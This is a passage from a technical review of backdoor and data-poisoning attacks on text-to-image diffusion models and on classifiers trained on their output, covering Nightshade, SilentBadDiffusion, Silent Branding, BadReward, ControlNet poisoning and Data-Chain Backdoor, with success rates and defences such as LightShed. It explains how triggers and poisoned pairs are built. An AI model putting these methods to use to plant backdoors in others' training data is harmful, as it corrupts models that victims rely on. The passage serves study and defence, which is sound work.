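| Dataset and poisoning rate | Target-caption training images with trigger | Generated images with trigger, wrong object | Generated images with trigger, right object | All generated images with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
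| ImageNette, 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |

So the trigger became between one and a half and just over two times as common.

The pictures of wrong objects mostly reflect the false captions. On ImageNette, these pictures were only slightly more common in the model's output than falsely captioned images were in the training data. Pan and colleagues also changed captions without adding a trigger, and the model still drew wrong objects for the target prompt.

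The garbage trucks with squares are more surprising because the training set contained none. The network has probably learned that this caption often goes with a truck and often with a square, but not that the two never occur together. Stronger guidance made triggered images more common, especially at a 10% poisoning rate. This fits the explanation, since the square appears only under the target caption and guidance exaggerates whatever sets a caption apart. On CIFAR-10, a sampler with more randomness produced fewer triggered images of the wrong class.

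Most of the triggered images showed the right object at a poisoning rate of 1% and the wrong one at 10%. Pan and colleagues call this shift a "phase transition" and place it at about 5%. The trend seems sound, but "phase transition" implies a sharper change than these figures show. They also write that triggered images of the right object become less common at high poisoning rates. Between 5% and 10%, the share of such images fell on Caltech15 but rose slightly on ImageNette, from 16.4% to 19.4%.

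Poisoning had a weaker effect when the captions were correct. Pan and colleagues trained a model on images prepared with a clean-label attack like Turner and colleagues'. The model generated the trigger more often than it appeared in the training data, but never generated the wrong object. The attack's adversarial changes to the images had little effect, presumably because a model that predicts noise doesn't share the weaknesses of the classifier they were designed for. Pan and colleagues don't consider this result strong enough to count as poisoning in the classical sense.

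### Poisoned duplicates and memorised images

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce their training images almost exactly, especially when the training set contains duplicates. Pan and colleagues compared poisoning random ImageNette images with poisoning duplicated ones, measuring how closely each generated image resembled its nearest training image. When the poisoned images were duplicates, the highest similarity scores rose from below 0.3 to well above it, and even pairs that scored 0.3 looked strikingly alike.

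Poisoning duplicates also strengthened the attack slightly. At a 5% rate on ImageNette, triggered pictures of the wrong object rose from 33.8% to 37.8%, and at 10% from 54.0% to 54.5%. On Caltech15 the increases were 2.3 and 3.9 percentage points. With 1,000 images per test, chance could produce differences of about two points, but every comparison went in the same direction, so there is probably a small effect.

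### Using a poisoned generator as a defence

A defender who suspects a dataset could train a diffusion model on it and inspect the generated images, where the trigger should be more common than in the training set. Pan and colleagues ran three existing poison detectors on both the training images and generated ones. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors did better on generated images in all 54 comparisons, but the improvement ranged from 0.001 to 0.252. The largest improvement, from 0.551 to 0.803, was for one detector on Caltech15 with 1% of the images poisoned with the blended cartoon. The method takes a lot of compute, since each diffusion model took about 24 hours to train on four GPUs.

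The generated images can also replace the original ones for training a classifier, with the prompts as labels. At low poisoning rates, a generated image with a trigger usually shows the object named in the prompt, so its label is correct. This resembles simply stamping the trigger on correctly labelled images, which Turner and colleagues found to be a weak attack on classifiers. The table gives the classifier's attack success rate.

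| Dataset and trigger | Poisoning rate | Trained on original images | Trained on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 1% | 87.1% | 0.7% |
| ImageNette, square | 5% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| ImageNette, warp | 5% | 99.8% | 3.4% |
| Caltech15, square | 1% | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Caltech15, blended cartoon | 1% | 83.0% | 47.7% |
| Caltech15, warp | 1% | 90.0% | 29.6% |

Pan and colleagues write that the success rate drops below 2% when 1% of the data is poisoned. That is true for ImageNette, but on Caltech15 only for the square. The classifier also loses accuracy on clean images, about 2.5 points on ImageNette with the square at a 1% rate and about nine on Caltech15.

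A diffusion model can also serve as a classifier. The classifier adds noise to an image, uses the model to predict that noise under each possible class, and picks the class with the smallest error. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, the attack succeeded 62.4% of the time against this classifier, compared with 99.4% against an ordinary network. At 5% poisoning the advantage nearly disappeared, with success rates of 97.0% and 100%.

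Discarding the pixels with the largest errors helped much more. For a triggered image's true class, the model's errors are concentrated around the trigger, so discarding those pixels removes much of the trigger's influence. With the strongest filtering that Pan and colleagues tested, the success rate fell to 13.6% at 1% poisoning and 39.0% at 5%, and clean accuracy fell by about three points.

### A retest with harder prompts

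*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on diffusion models, compared Pan and colleagues' data-only method with an attack called BadT2I. Both aimed to make a small image appear in the corner of generated pictures. This time the prompts were detailed scene descriptions instead of "A photo of a" plus a class name. Pan and colleagues' method succeeded 34.1% of the time and BadT2I 99.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that poisoning a small part of the dataset, as in BadNets, is less effective in practical settings.

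The data-only model did badly on clean prompts too. Its FID was 105, compared with 21 for BadT2I, and only 19% of the details Lin and colleagues checked in its images matched the prompt, compared with 85% for BadT2I. Fine-tuning on a few classes with very simple captions may have damaged its ability to follow detailed prompts, whether or not the images were poisoned. The comparison covers only the two attacked models, so it can't separate the effect of the poison from that of the captions. Still, the results suggest that the figures from ImageNette and Caltech15 may not apply to general-purpose generators.

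### Does BadT2I change the loss?

BadT2I uses a trigger in the prompt, and published accounts disagree about what such attacks change. Pan and colleagues list BadT2I as altering the training objective. But Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, write that in text-trigger attacks generally, the attacker manipulates only the dataset.

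The original paper supports Pan and colleagues. Despite the title, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, assume an attacker who controls the training process. For the version of BadT2I that adds a patch to generated images, the loss is

$$\lambda\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t, t, c')\big\|^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\big\|\hat\epsilon(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

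where $\tilde x_t$ is a noisy image with the patch, $c'$ is a caption with the trigger, and $\hat\epsilon$ is a frozen copy of the clean model. The left-hand term is the standard loss on poisoned pairs. The right-hand term trains the model to imitate the clean copy on clean prompts, which no dataset can make a victim's software do. Two other versions, which replace one object with another or change the picture's style, use the frozen copy in both terms.

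Zhai and colleagues report success rates of 88.5% to 98.8% for patches, 65.8% to 73.0% for objects and 60.1% to 75.7% for styles, with FID scores close to the clean model's. They also tested the patch attack without the additional term, which is ordinary training on poisoned data. This also planted a backdoor, but the patches were less accurate and the clean images were worse. Truong and Le's description fits this simpler version and the caption attack in *VillanDiffusion*, but not BadT2I as published.

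Because Zhai and colleagues controlled training, they could also use everyday words as a trigger. When they simply trained on poisoned pairs, the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of the trigger's words. They fixed this by adding fragments of the trigger to the captions in the right-hand term, which taught the model to treat incomplete triggers as normal text.

Pan and colleagues compared their own attack with BadT2I on 500 pictures of cats and dogs, with simple captions for both. At a 10% poisoning rate, the chosen patch appeared in 38.4% of BadT2I's images and 24.8% of theirs. At 50%, it appeared in 87.6% and 76.0%. BadT2I's FID was about two points lower at both rates. BadT2I, which alters the loss, did better on every measure, but the gap was much smaller than in Lin and colleagues' test. BadT2I also had a trigger in the prompt, so the altered loss may not account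 for the whole difference.

### Low poisoning rates with an altered loss

Two more recent attacks put the trigger back in the starting noise and make it hard to see. *UIBDiffusion* (2024) describes a trigger based on universal adversarial perturbations, which are faint patterns originally designed to make classifiers fail on almost any image. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) starts from a clean diffusion model and searches for a faint trigger that already pushes its output towards the target image, so the model needs less retraining to complete the backdoor.

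Truong and Le report a success rate of more than 85% on CIFAR-10 with only 0.5% of the images poisoned, or about 250 images, when the target was a picture of a hat. For two other targets the rates were 83% and 81%. They also tested the older attacks with the hat:

| Poisoning rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

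The abstract of *UIBDiffusion* reports higher success than earlier attacks at low poisoning rates, but in these tests the attack did worse than VillanDiffusion at 5% and 10%. The tests better supported the claim that it is hard to detect, since three defences that try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model caught neither UIBDiffusion nor TooBad.

Both attacks alter the training loss. TooBad plants its trigger with VillanDiffusion's altered mixing step and loss, and according to Truong and Le, so does UIBDiffusion. Truong and Le justify the low poisoning rate on the grounds that attackers can usually poison only a small part of the training data. But the attacker they describe fine-tunes the model and then publishes it, and so can poison as many images as they like. A low rate may still shorten training and do less damage to clean images. It doesn't mean that a stranger who slipped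 250 pictures into a victim's dataset could plant the same backdoor, because the victim's software would mix those pictures with noise in the standard way and the trigger would never reach the starting noise.

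## Poisoned web images and text-to-image models

An attacker who can't control a diffusion model's starting noise can still supply captions. Training never mixes captions with noise, and the network receives them in full at every step. Developers train text-to-image models on hundreds of millions of web images and the text that website owners attached to them, so anyone with a website may be able to supply both the image and the caption in a training pair without changing the loss.

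Pan and colleagues' false captions worked on small datasets, where the attacker had poisoned a large share of the images for one caption. An attacker would seem to need millions of images to poison a web-scale dataset the same way.

### Few training images per concept

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that an attacker who wants to spoil one prompt has a much smaller target than the whole dataset. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million captioned images, the word "dog" is associated with about 0.1% of the images and "fantasy" with 0.04%. More than 92% of the nouns they counted are each associated with less than 0.04%, or 240,000 images. They call this "concept sparsity".

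The first attack was a simple dirty-label one that paired captions about dogs with pictures of cats. One victim was a model trained from scratch on a million pairs, about 2,260 of them related to each attacked concept. People judged 82% of its pictures for the attacked concept to be wrong after training with 500 poisoned pairs, and 98% with 1,000. The attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time with 1,000 poisoned pairs against three pretrained models, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), that were updated on 100,000 new pairs each.

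### Nightshade

A filter that checks whether captions match their images caught 89% of these poisoned pairs. Nightshade gets past such filters by starting from a real picture of a dog, $x$, with a truthful caption. The attacker generates a typical picture of a cat, $x^a$, and looks for a faint change $\delta$ to the dog picture that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x^a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| < p$$

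Here $F$ is the image encoder of an openly available text-to-image model, $D$ is a distance and $p$ limits how visible the change may be. A person sees a dog and a caption about a dog, but Stable Diffusion trains on the encoder's compressed version of the image, which is close to the compressed version of a cat image. The pair therefore looks clean-label but has much the same effect as a cat image with a dog caption.

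Nightshade also needs fewer images than the simple attack because its examples are more consistent. Ordinary pictures of dogs differ in composition, style and caption, so their gradients partly cancel. The attacker chooses captions that focus on the dog and selects cats that all look typical, so the updates mostly push the model in the same direction.

With 100 poisoned images, 85% of SDXL's pictures for the attacked concept failed an automatic check of whether they showed the right thing. With 200, 96% failed. Clean models fail less than 8% of the time. The check counts any wrong picture as a failure, so the 85% may include pictures that didn't show a cat. Some pictures that passed were still useless, such as a dog with six legs. In a user study, participants found only 20% of the "correct" pictures usable after 50 poisoned images.

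The word "dog" is the trigger, so every user who asks for a dog activates the attack, as with the garbage trucks in Pan and colleagues' work.

Shan and colleagues list ten popular prompt words, which appear with an average of 0.07% of images. At that rate, only about 70 of the 100,000 new clean pairs would contain a given word. The 100 poisoned images could then outnumber the clean ones for that word in the update, even though SDXL's original training included far more clean ones.

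For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the clean data and averaged about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. If the same proportion held for training from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, an attacker would need about 1,400 images for "alien", 12,500 for "dragon" and almost 400,000 for "portrait". The triggers in Manoj and Blum's theory avoid this scaling because clean data doesn't counteract them, whereas Nightshade's poisoned dog images have to outweigh the effect of clean dog images.

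### How the damage spreads

A user can't avoid the poison in "dog" by asking for a "puppy" or a "husky" instead. The text encoder gives related words similar representations, so changing how the model responds to one word also changes how it responds to related words. Shan and colleagues grouped other concepts by their distance from the poisoned concept in SDXL's text encoder and measured how often the model generated incorrect images of them.

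| Distance from poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The results in the last row are no worse than a clean model's. Distance in the encoder doesn't capture every connection, though. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter, when the prompt mentioned only his name.

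The damage from separate attacks can also accumulate. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, SDXL's FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6, and even prompts that hadn't been targeted produced poor images. A model that outputs pure noise scored 49.4. But 250 attacks of this size require 25,000 images, or a fifth of the training data if the clean part of the update stayed at 100,000. A single attacker couldn't easily arrange that, but thousands of artists acting separately might, and Shan and colleagues intended the attack for artists.

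### A protection tool and its removal

Artists who don't want companies to train on their work can say so in a website's instructions to scrapers or sign an opt-out list, but a company can ignore both, and the artist has no reliable way to find out. Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a deterrent that would make scraping without permission risky enough that companies prefer to pay for licences. They released it as a free application, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. An earlier tool, Glaze, has the narrower aim of stopping people from copying one artist's style by fine-tuning a model on 10 or 20 of that artist's pictures.

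Shan and colleagues tested several filters against Nightshade. Filters that removed images with unusually high loss, or with captions that seemed not to match, caught only 47% of the poisoned images and discarded 10% of the clean ones. Out of 300 poisoned images, about 159 remained, which was still enough for the attack to work. They added that even a perfect detector would not defeat Nightshade's purpose, because a company that discarded every Nightshade image would not be training on those images.

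Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, answered both points. LightShed identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. It then removes the perturbation, so a company could train on the picture after all. Since anyone can download the protection tools, Foerster and colleagues could make as many protected images as they wanted and train a network on the traces. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it, the network suppresses the content of a picture, amplifies the pattern that the tool left, and produces an estimate $\hat\delta$ of the perturbation. Subtracting the estimate gives the cleaned picture:

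$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

The earlier filters looked for signs that an image would harm training, but many clean web images show the same signs. LightShed looks for the pattern that the tool adds to an image, which clean images don't have. This probably explains the large difference in detection. It also suggests that LightShed may miss images altered by a private tool, because the tool's developer wouldn't share examples of its pattern. However, Foerster and colleagues report that a single LightShed model can recognise several perturbation methods.

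People had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by mid-2025, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster works. The researchers present LightShed as a warning to artists and a reason to build better protection. They share the code only on request and for research, according to the LightShed project page. The same result is good news for developers worried about malicious poisoning.

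### Silent Branding: a logo without a trigger

Nightshade changes what a model draws for one word and related words. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) aimed to make a company's logo appear in pictures whatever the user asked for.

The attack by Jang and colleagues relies on the tendency of text-to-image models to reproduce whatever recurs in their training images. They fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. When they then prompted the model for "a cozy campfire scene" and other ordinary subjects, the toy appeared in every picture. The standard loss probably explains why. The network has to predict the noise over the whole picture, including the toy, but the caption doesn't indicate whether a toy is there. The network can reduce its error by treating a toy as likely in every picture, without linking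 it to any word. Jang and colleagues compare this with a familiar problem in personalisation, where a model taught a new subject from a few photographs also learns a background that recurs in them.

To apply this to logos, the attacker first trains an image generator to draw the logo. The attacker then uses it to find a place in each picture where a logo would look natural, such as the side of a backpack, and to redraw that small area with the logo in the style of the original picture. The attacker leaves the captions unchanged and uploads the result to a data-sharing site as a high-quality dataset. Users who download it fine-tune their own models in the normal way.

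Jang and colleagues tested eight logos that the model had never seen and six real ones on two datasets, one of general high-quality images and one for learning a particular art style. They report high success rates without a trigger, and no loss of image quality or agreement with the prompt. They counted an attack as successful if a logo detector found the logo in the model's output. The same detector had decided during poisoning whether an inserted logo was recognisable, so it's useful that they also had people and GPT-4o look for logos in the generated images. They also asked people to reject manipulated training images. Rejection rates were between 0.5% and 1.5% for both poisoned images and untouched originals, so people could not tell the two apart.

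This evidence concerns pictures viewed one at a time, which is also how Jang and colleagues define stealth. The attack works because the logo recurs, so someone who compared the pictures could find the pattern. Repeating the logo also requires control over a good part of the training set, which someone who publishes a whole dataset has but someone who posts a few pictures for a web scraper lacks.

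### SilentBadDiffusion: a picture in pieces

Developers can try to avoid copyright trouble by keeping protected images out of the training data. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who gets around this. The attacker owns the copyright in a picture and wants a company's model to reproduce it so they can sue. They can't change the training pipeline, but they know where the company gets its data and can, for instance, buy expired web addresses from which the company still downloads images.

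SilentBadDiffusion splits a target picture into pieces and puts them in separate training images, so the model never trains on the whole picture. For a painting of a fox with a brass lantern beside a red door, the attacker cuts out the fox, the lantern and the door, writes a descriptive phrase for each, and uses an image generator to create new scenes around each piece. One poisoned image might show the same fox in a snowy field, with a caption that includes the fox's phrase. After ordinary training, a prompt that combines all the phrases leads the model to put the pieces back together. This prompt is the trigger, and it reads like any other description. Other prompts produce normal pictures, so the attack is a backdoor in the usual sense.

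Wang, Shen and colleagues state the attacker's task as two conditions:

$$F\big(M(y^t),\,x^t\big) > \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{x\in D_p} F(x,x^t) < \tau$$

The picture that model $M$ generates from the trigger prompt $y^t$ must be very similar to the protected picture $x^t$, but no poisoned image may be too similar to $x^t$. A copy-detection network computes the similarity $F$, and a score above 0.5 counts as infringement, though a court might judge differently. In tests with Pokémon pictures, the most similar poisoned images scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.49 for the most similar clean images in the same dataset.

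With 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced infringing images in 33% of attempts when fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures and 48% when fine-tuned on pictures from the image generator Midjourney. With about 118 poisoned images among 60,000 clean ones, the rate was only 1.13%. That may still be enough for this attacker, who can run the prompt a hundred times and needs only one infringing image to show a judge.

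Success seems to depend more on the poisoning rate than on the number of poisoned images. About 118 poisoned images among 30,000 clean ones (a poisoning rate of 0.40%) gave a success rate of 4.6%, and 36 among 10,000 (0.36%) gave 3.7%. As with Nightshade, the attack becomes harder when the victim collects more clean data.

The title of the paper refers to a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion, each with 10% of the data poisoned.

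| Version | Infringement rate, Pokémon | Infringement rate, Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| 1.2 | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| 1.3 | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| 1.4 | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 1.5 | 31.4% | 45.5% |

The later versions also needed fewer passes through the data before they first infringed. Wang, Shen and colleagues argue that the attack uses the model's ability to combine several things from one prompt, so a model that is better at this is easier to attack. This is plausible, and Pan and colleagues saw something related when their model drew garbage trucks with squares although no training image had both. But the five versions share one architecture and differ mainly in training time and data. Almost all of the increase comes before version 1.4, and 1.5 is slightly less vulnerable, which Wang, Shen and colleagues attribute to it following prompts slightly less well. We can infer little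 from this comparison about models with other architectures, or about today's much more capable ones.

The attack needs a picture that can be divided into recognisable pieces, and Wang, Shen and colleagues leave attacks on an artist's style to future work.

### ControlNet: a trigger in the control image

A ControlNet is an add-on that lets a user guide a diffusion model with a second image, such as a drawing of the edges the picture should follow. The ControlNet learns a correction to the noise prediction of the original model, which stays frozen. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned the ControlNet's training data and kept the standard loss.

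The attack added a small logo to the corner of some training images and recomputed their edge maps, so that the logo's outline appeared in the maps. It then replaced each of those images with the same sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe picture. The outline in the edge map is the trigger. Training mixes noise into the target picture but not into the edge map, so the network receives the trigger without noise at every step. An attacker who can only poison the data can therefore use a visual trigger in the input, which BadDiffusion could do only by changing the loss.

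The table shows how often the trigger worked, for ControlNets trained on 1,000 images.

| Images and base model | 1% poisoned | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet, Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Faces, Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

So ten poisoned images were enough in three of the four cases. The rates don't rise steadily with the amount of poison, which suggests they vary a good deal from run to run. They may also be inflated, because Lapid and Dubin stopped training early if the attack reached 100% on a validation set. A victim unaware of the attack couldn't do this. Lapid and Dubin describe an attacker who takes no part in training, but they also expect users to download ready-made ControlNets. An attacker who trains and publishes a ControlNet can stop training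 when the attack succeeds.

The backdoor's trigger had almost no effect when the user gave the ControlNet only a weak influence over the picture.

### BadReward: poisoned preferences

Many developers now finish training an image model on human preferences. People see two images for the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model $r$ learns to predict their choices by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p,x_w) - r(p,x_l)\big)$$

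where $p$ is the prompt, $x_w$ the preferred image, $x_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns the difference into a probability. The developer then trains the generator to make images that earn high rewards. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the generator on the choices without a separate reward model.

*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, a method for poisoning the reward model. The attacker contributes pairs of images but doesn't control which one people choose. To link "CEO" with baldness, for example, the attacker takes a good picture of a CEO with hair, alters it slightly so that an image encoder represents it much like a picture of a bald CEO, and pairs it with a worse image. Honest annotators choose the better picture, and the reward model learns to favour the features of baldness whenever the prompt mentions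 a CEO. Nightshade alters a generator's captioned training images in the same way. The trigger is again an ordinary phrase, which users will type without knowing anything is wrong.

Duan and colleagues tested six such pairings on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with both training methods and 2% of the preference data poisoned. In 21 of the 24 combinations, the chosen feature appeared in more than half of the pictures for the trigger phrase. The highest rate was 96.9%. Clean models showed the feature in at most 27% of pictures, and usually in fewer than 10%. In a small blind study with 120 poisoned pairs, annotators preferred the poisoned image in 92% and flagged fewer than 1% as odd. However, the attacker has to know which encoder the developer uses and get images into the annotation process, which Duan and colleagues assume but don't demonstrate.

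The clearest failure was an attempt to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in anime style. The clean model used that style in none of 256 pictures, and after poisoned reward training it did so in 2%. Duan and colleagues suggest that the attack failed because a reward can only strengthen something the model already produces sometimes. Direct preference optimisation doesn't depend on the model's own samples, but it reached only 16%.

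Preference training can also weaken the effect of earlier poisoning. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on poisoned data until it drew Donald Trump when asked for a joker. They then trained it on clean preferences with a variety of joker prompts, and the effect gradually faded. They also ran Nightshade on the same model for comparison, and it produced the attacker's chosen feature in 52% to 94% of pictures after poisoned fine-tuning. Clean preference training might remove some of that effect too, at least for the prompts it covered.

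## Image generators that pass a trigger on to classifiers

Developers who lack real images for training a classifier often add images from a diffusion model, prompting it for pictures of each class and using the class name as the label. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that this practice can carry a backdoor from the generator into the classifier, even though the attacker never touches the classifier owner's own data or code.

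### The three stages

The attacker adds a trigger to images of one class, such as aeroplanes, and leaves the labels correct. A diffusion model trained on these images and on clean images of the other classes learns to draw aeroplanes that carry the trigger. The training loss is the standard noise-prediction error. The attacker then publishes the model.

Next, a developer downloads the model and generates images of every class. The prompts contain only the class names, and the labels are correct because a prompt for an aeroplane produces an image of an aeroplane.

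Finally, the developer mixes the generated images with clean real ones and trains a classifier with cross-entropy. Only generated aeroplanes carry the trigger, so the classifier learns to associate the trigger with aeroplanes. The attacker can later add the trigger to a picture of a truck to make the classifier label it an aeroplane. For the classifier, this is ordinary clean-label poisoning in which the poisoned images come from the generator.

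Lu and colleagues call their attack the first backdoor attack on diffusion-based augmentation. Pan and colleagues had already trained classifiers on a poisoned generator's images, but they did so as a defence, and it usually weakened the backdoor. The results probably differ partly because Pan and colleagues used triggers that depend on false labels, while Lu and colleagues took theirs from attacks designed for true labels.

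### COMBAT and the other triggers

One of these attacks, SIG, adds the same faint stripes to every poisoned image. Another, Narcissus, adds a fixed pattern optimised against a clean classifier. COMBAT makes a different faint pattern for each image.

*COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training a trigger-making network and a surrogate classifier, because the best trigger depends on the poisoned classifier, which doesn't exist until the attacker has chosen a trigger. The surrogate takes a step on partly poisoned data with the ordinary loss, which the victim's classifier will also use unchanged. The trigger network then takes a step towards patterns that make the surrogate predict the target class.

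At first, this process produced patterns that fooled even classifiers trained only on clean data, with a 91% success rate on CIFAR-10. Huynh and colleagues added a penalty for patterns that mislead a clean classifier, which reduced this rate to 6.6%. The success rate against poisoned classifiers was 97.7%, so the final trigger depended on the poison.

With 5% of the training images poisoned, COMBAT also succeeded 83.8% of the time on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and 99.8% on celebrity faces. A detector that looks for very fine detail at first caught every poisoned image, so Huynh and colleagues removed the finest detail from the patterns. The detector then caught between 16% and 34% of the poisoned images.

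### Results with a generator trained from scratch

Lu and colleagues added a trigger to every CIFAR-10 image of the target class and trained a generator from scratch. They then mixed generated and real images in equal numbers, so that 5% of the classifier's training data carried the trigger. In a second test, they added the trigger to only half of the target class, which lowered this share to 2.5%. The table compares the resulting attack success rates with those from poisoning real images directly.

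| Trigger | Real images, 5% | Generated images, 5% | Real images, 2.5% | Generated images, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |

The range of about 60% to nearly 100% holds only when the attacker adds the trigger to every image in the target class. For a fourth trigger, a faint version of Turner and colleagues' patch, the figure fell to 14% when only half of the class carried it. The generator may have reproduced the patch but not the adversarial changes that their attack also needs.

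The poisoned generators' FID scores were between 9.0 and 9.5, compared with 9.0 for a clean one. Classifiers trained with their images had a clean accuracy of 94.2% to 94.6%, slightly higher than the 93.8% of a classifier trained on clean real images. But that classifier had half as much data, so the gain doesn't show that poisoned images are as useful as clean generated ones.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of CLIP, a public model that relates images to text, using 2,000 generated images per class and no real images. Clean generated images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.6% to 83.0%, and poisoned ones raised it to 81.6–81.7%. The attack success rate was 73.9% with Narcissus, 64.5% with COMBAT and 60.3% with SIG, the reverse of the earlier order.

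The final layer can use only features that CLIP already extracts, which may favour a trigger optimised to resemble the target class. But early versions of COMBAT showed that an optimised pattern can also fool a classifier trained on clean data, so some of Narcissus's success may not come from the poisoned images.

### Why some triggers survive better

A generator learns a trigger only to the extent that drawing it lowers the noise-prediction error. Suppose the training image is $x_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the trigger, and the network accounts for everything except the trigger. From the mixing formula, its noise estimate is wrong by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\delta$, which adds

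$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

to the squared error. A trigger half as strong adds only a quarter as much, so training puts much less pressure on the network to learn it. At the strengths that Lu and colleagues used, ignoring SIG's stripes would cost the network roughly three times as much as ignoring Narcissus and eight times as much as ignoring COMBAT.

The shape of the trigger probably matters as well. At the noisiest steps, only broad features of an image stand out, so the network can draw stripes across the whole picture early but has to add a fine pattern near the end.

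A fixed pattern should also be easier to learn than one that varies. Squared error is lowest when the network predicts the average of all the images that could lie behind the noise. A fixed pattern appears in that average at full strength, but patterns that vary from image to image partly cancel out. By that reasoning alone, Narcissus should have survived better than COMBAT, but it did worse, possibly because COMBAT's trigger lacks very fine detail. The three triggers differ in strength, shape and variability, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

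Lu and colleagues also found that in images generated in only three or five steps, the trigger was plainly visible while the object was still blurred. With 30 or 50 steps, the trigger blended into the picture. Images from a clean generator showed no such pattern. This evidence comes from looking at sample images, not from a measurement, but it fits the idea that the network learns the trigger as a coarse feature of the class.

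### Why Stable Diffusion resisted a fine trigger

Training a large generator from scratch takes a lot of compute. Lu and colleagues used 393 GPU-hours to train one on 200 ImageNet classes, but only about one GPU-hour to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten. The longer run also used faster GPUs, so the gap in compute is wider than the gap in hours. An attacker would therefore much rather start from a pretrained model.

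Plain fine-tuning with the COMBAT trigger, however, gave an attack success rate of only 2.5%. Lu and colleagues name three obstacles:

- **Strong prior training.** Stable Diffusion has already learned from a huge number of images what an aeroplane looks like without a trigger. Leaving out a faint pattern adds little to the loss, so a short fine-tuning run hardly changes what the model draws.
- **Image compression.** Stable Diffusion's encoder reduces each block of 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 colour values, to about four numbers. It keeps what people notice and discards much of the faint detail, possibly including the trigger, before the noise-prediction loss is computed.
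- **Smoothing during denoising.** The model's predictions at each step favour typical images, so small irregularities that do survive compression tend to fade.

A fine-tuned generator can reproduce triggers, since Stable Diffusion reproduced visible squares and cartoons after Pan and colleagues fine-tuned it with the standard loss. Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues (2023) provide related evidence from a generator that had never trained on the triggers. In *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data*, they used a public diffusion model to make a variation of every image in a poisoned dataset, then trained classifiers on the variations with the original labels.

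On Imagenette, a backdoor triggered by a blue square still worked 98.6% of the time. When the trigger was faint random noise across the whole image, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 10.9%. The rate also fell to 10.6% for a black-and-white checkerboard square, which is easy to see, so a visible trigger doesn't always survive.

Lu and colleagues partly restored their attack by changing both the trigger and the fine-tuning loss, which raised the success rate to 46.5%, still well below the results on CIFAR-10. These tests also used stronger triggers than the training images did, two and a half times as strong in COMBAT's case.

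The gap between 2.5% and 46.5% may exaggerate the effect of the altered loss. The 2.5% model appears to have trained only on triggered images of the target class. Another version reached 38.7% with the changed trigger and the ordinary loss on the other classes, but without the extra terms that push the model away from its old behaviour. It is therefore unclear how much of the recovery required a new objective.

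Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also an old model. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence for this kind of propagation comes from diffusion models. Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, are flow-based, meaning they learn to move noise towards an image along a continuous path. Nobody yet knows whether triggers pass through them the same way.

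### Whose loss stays the same

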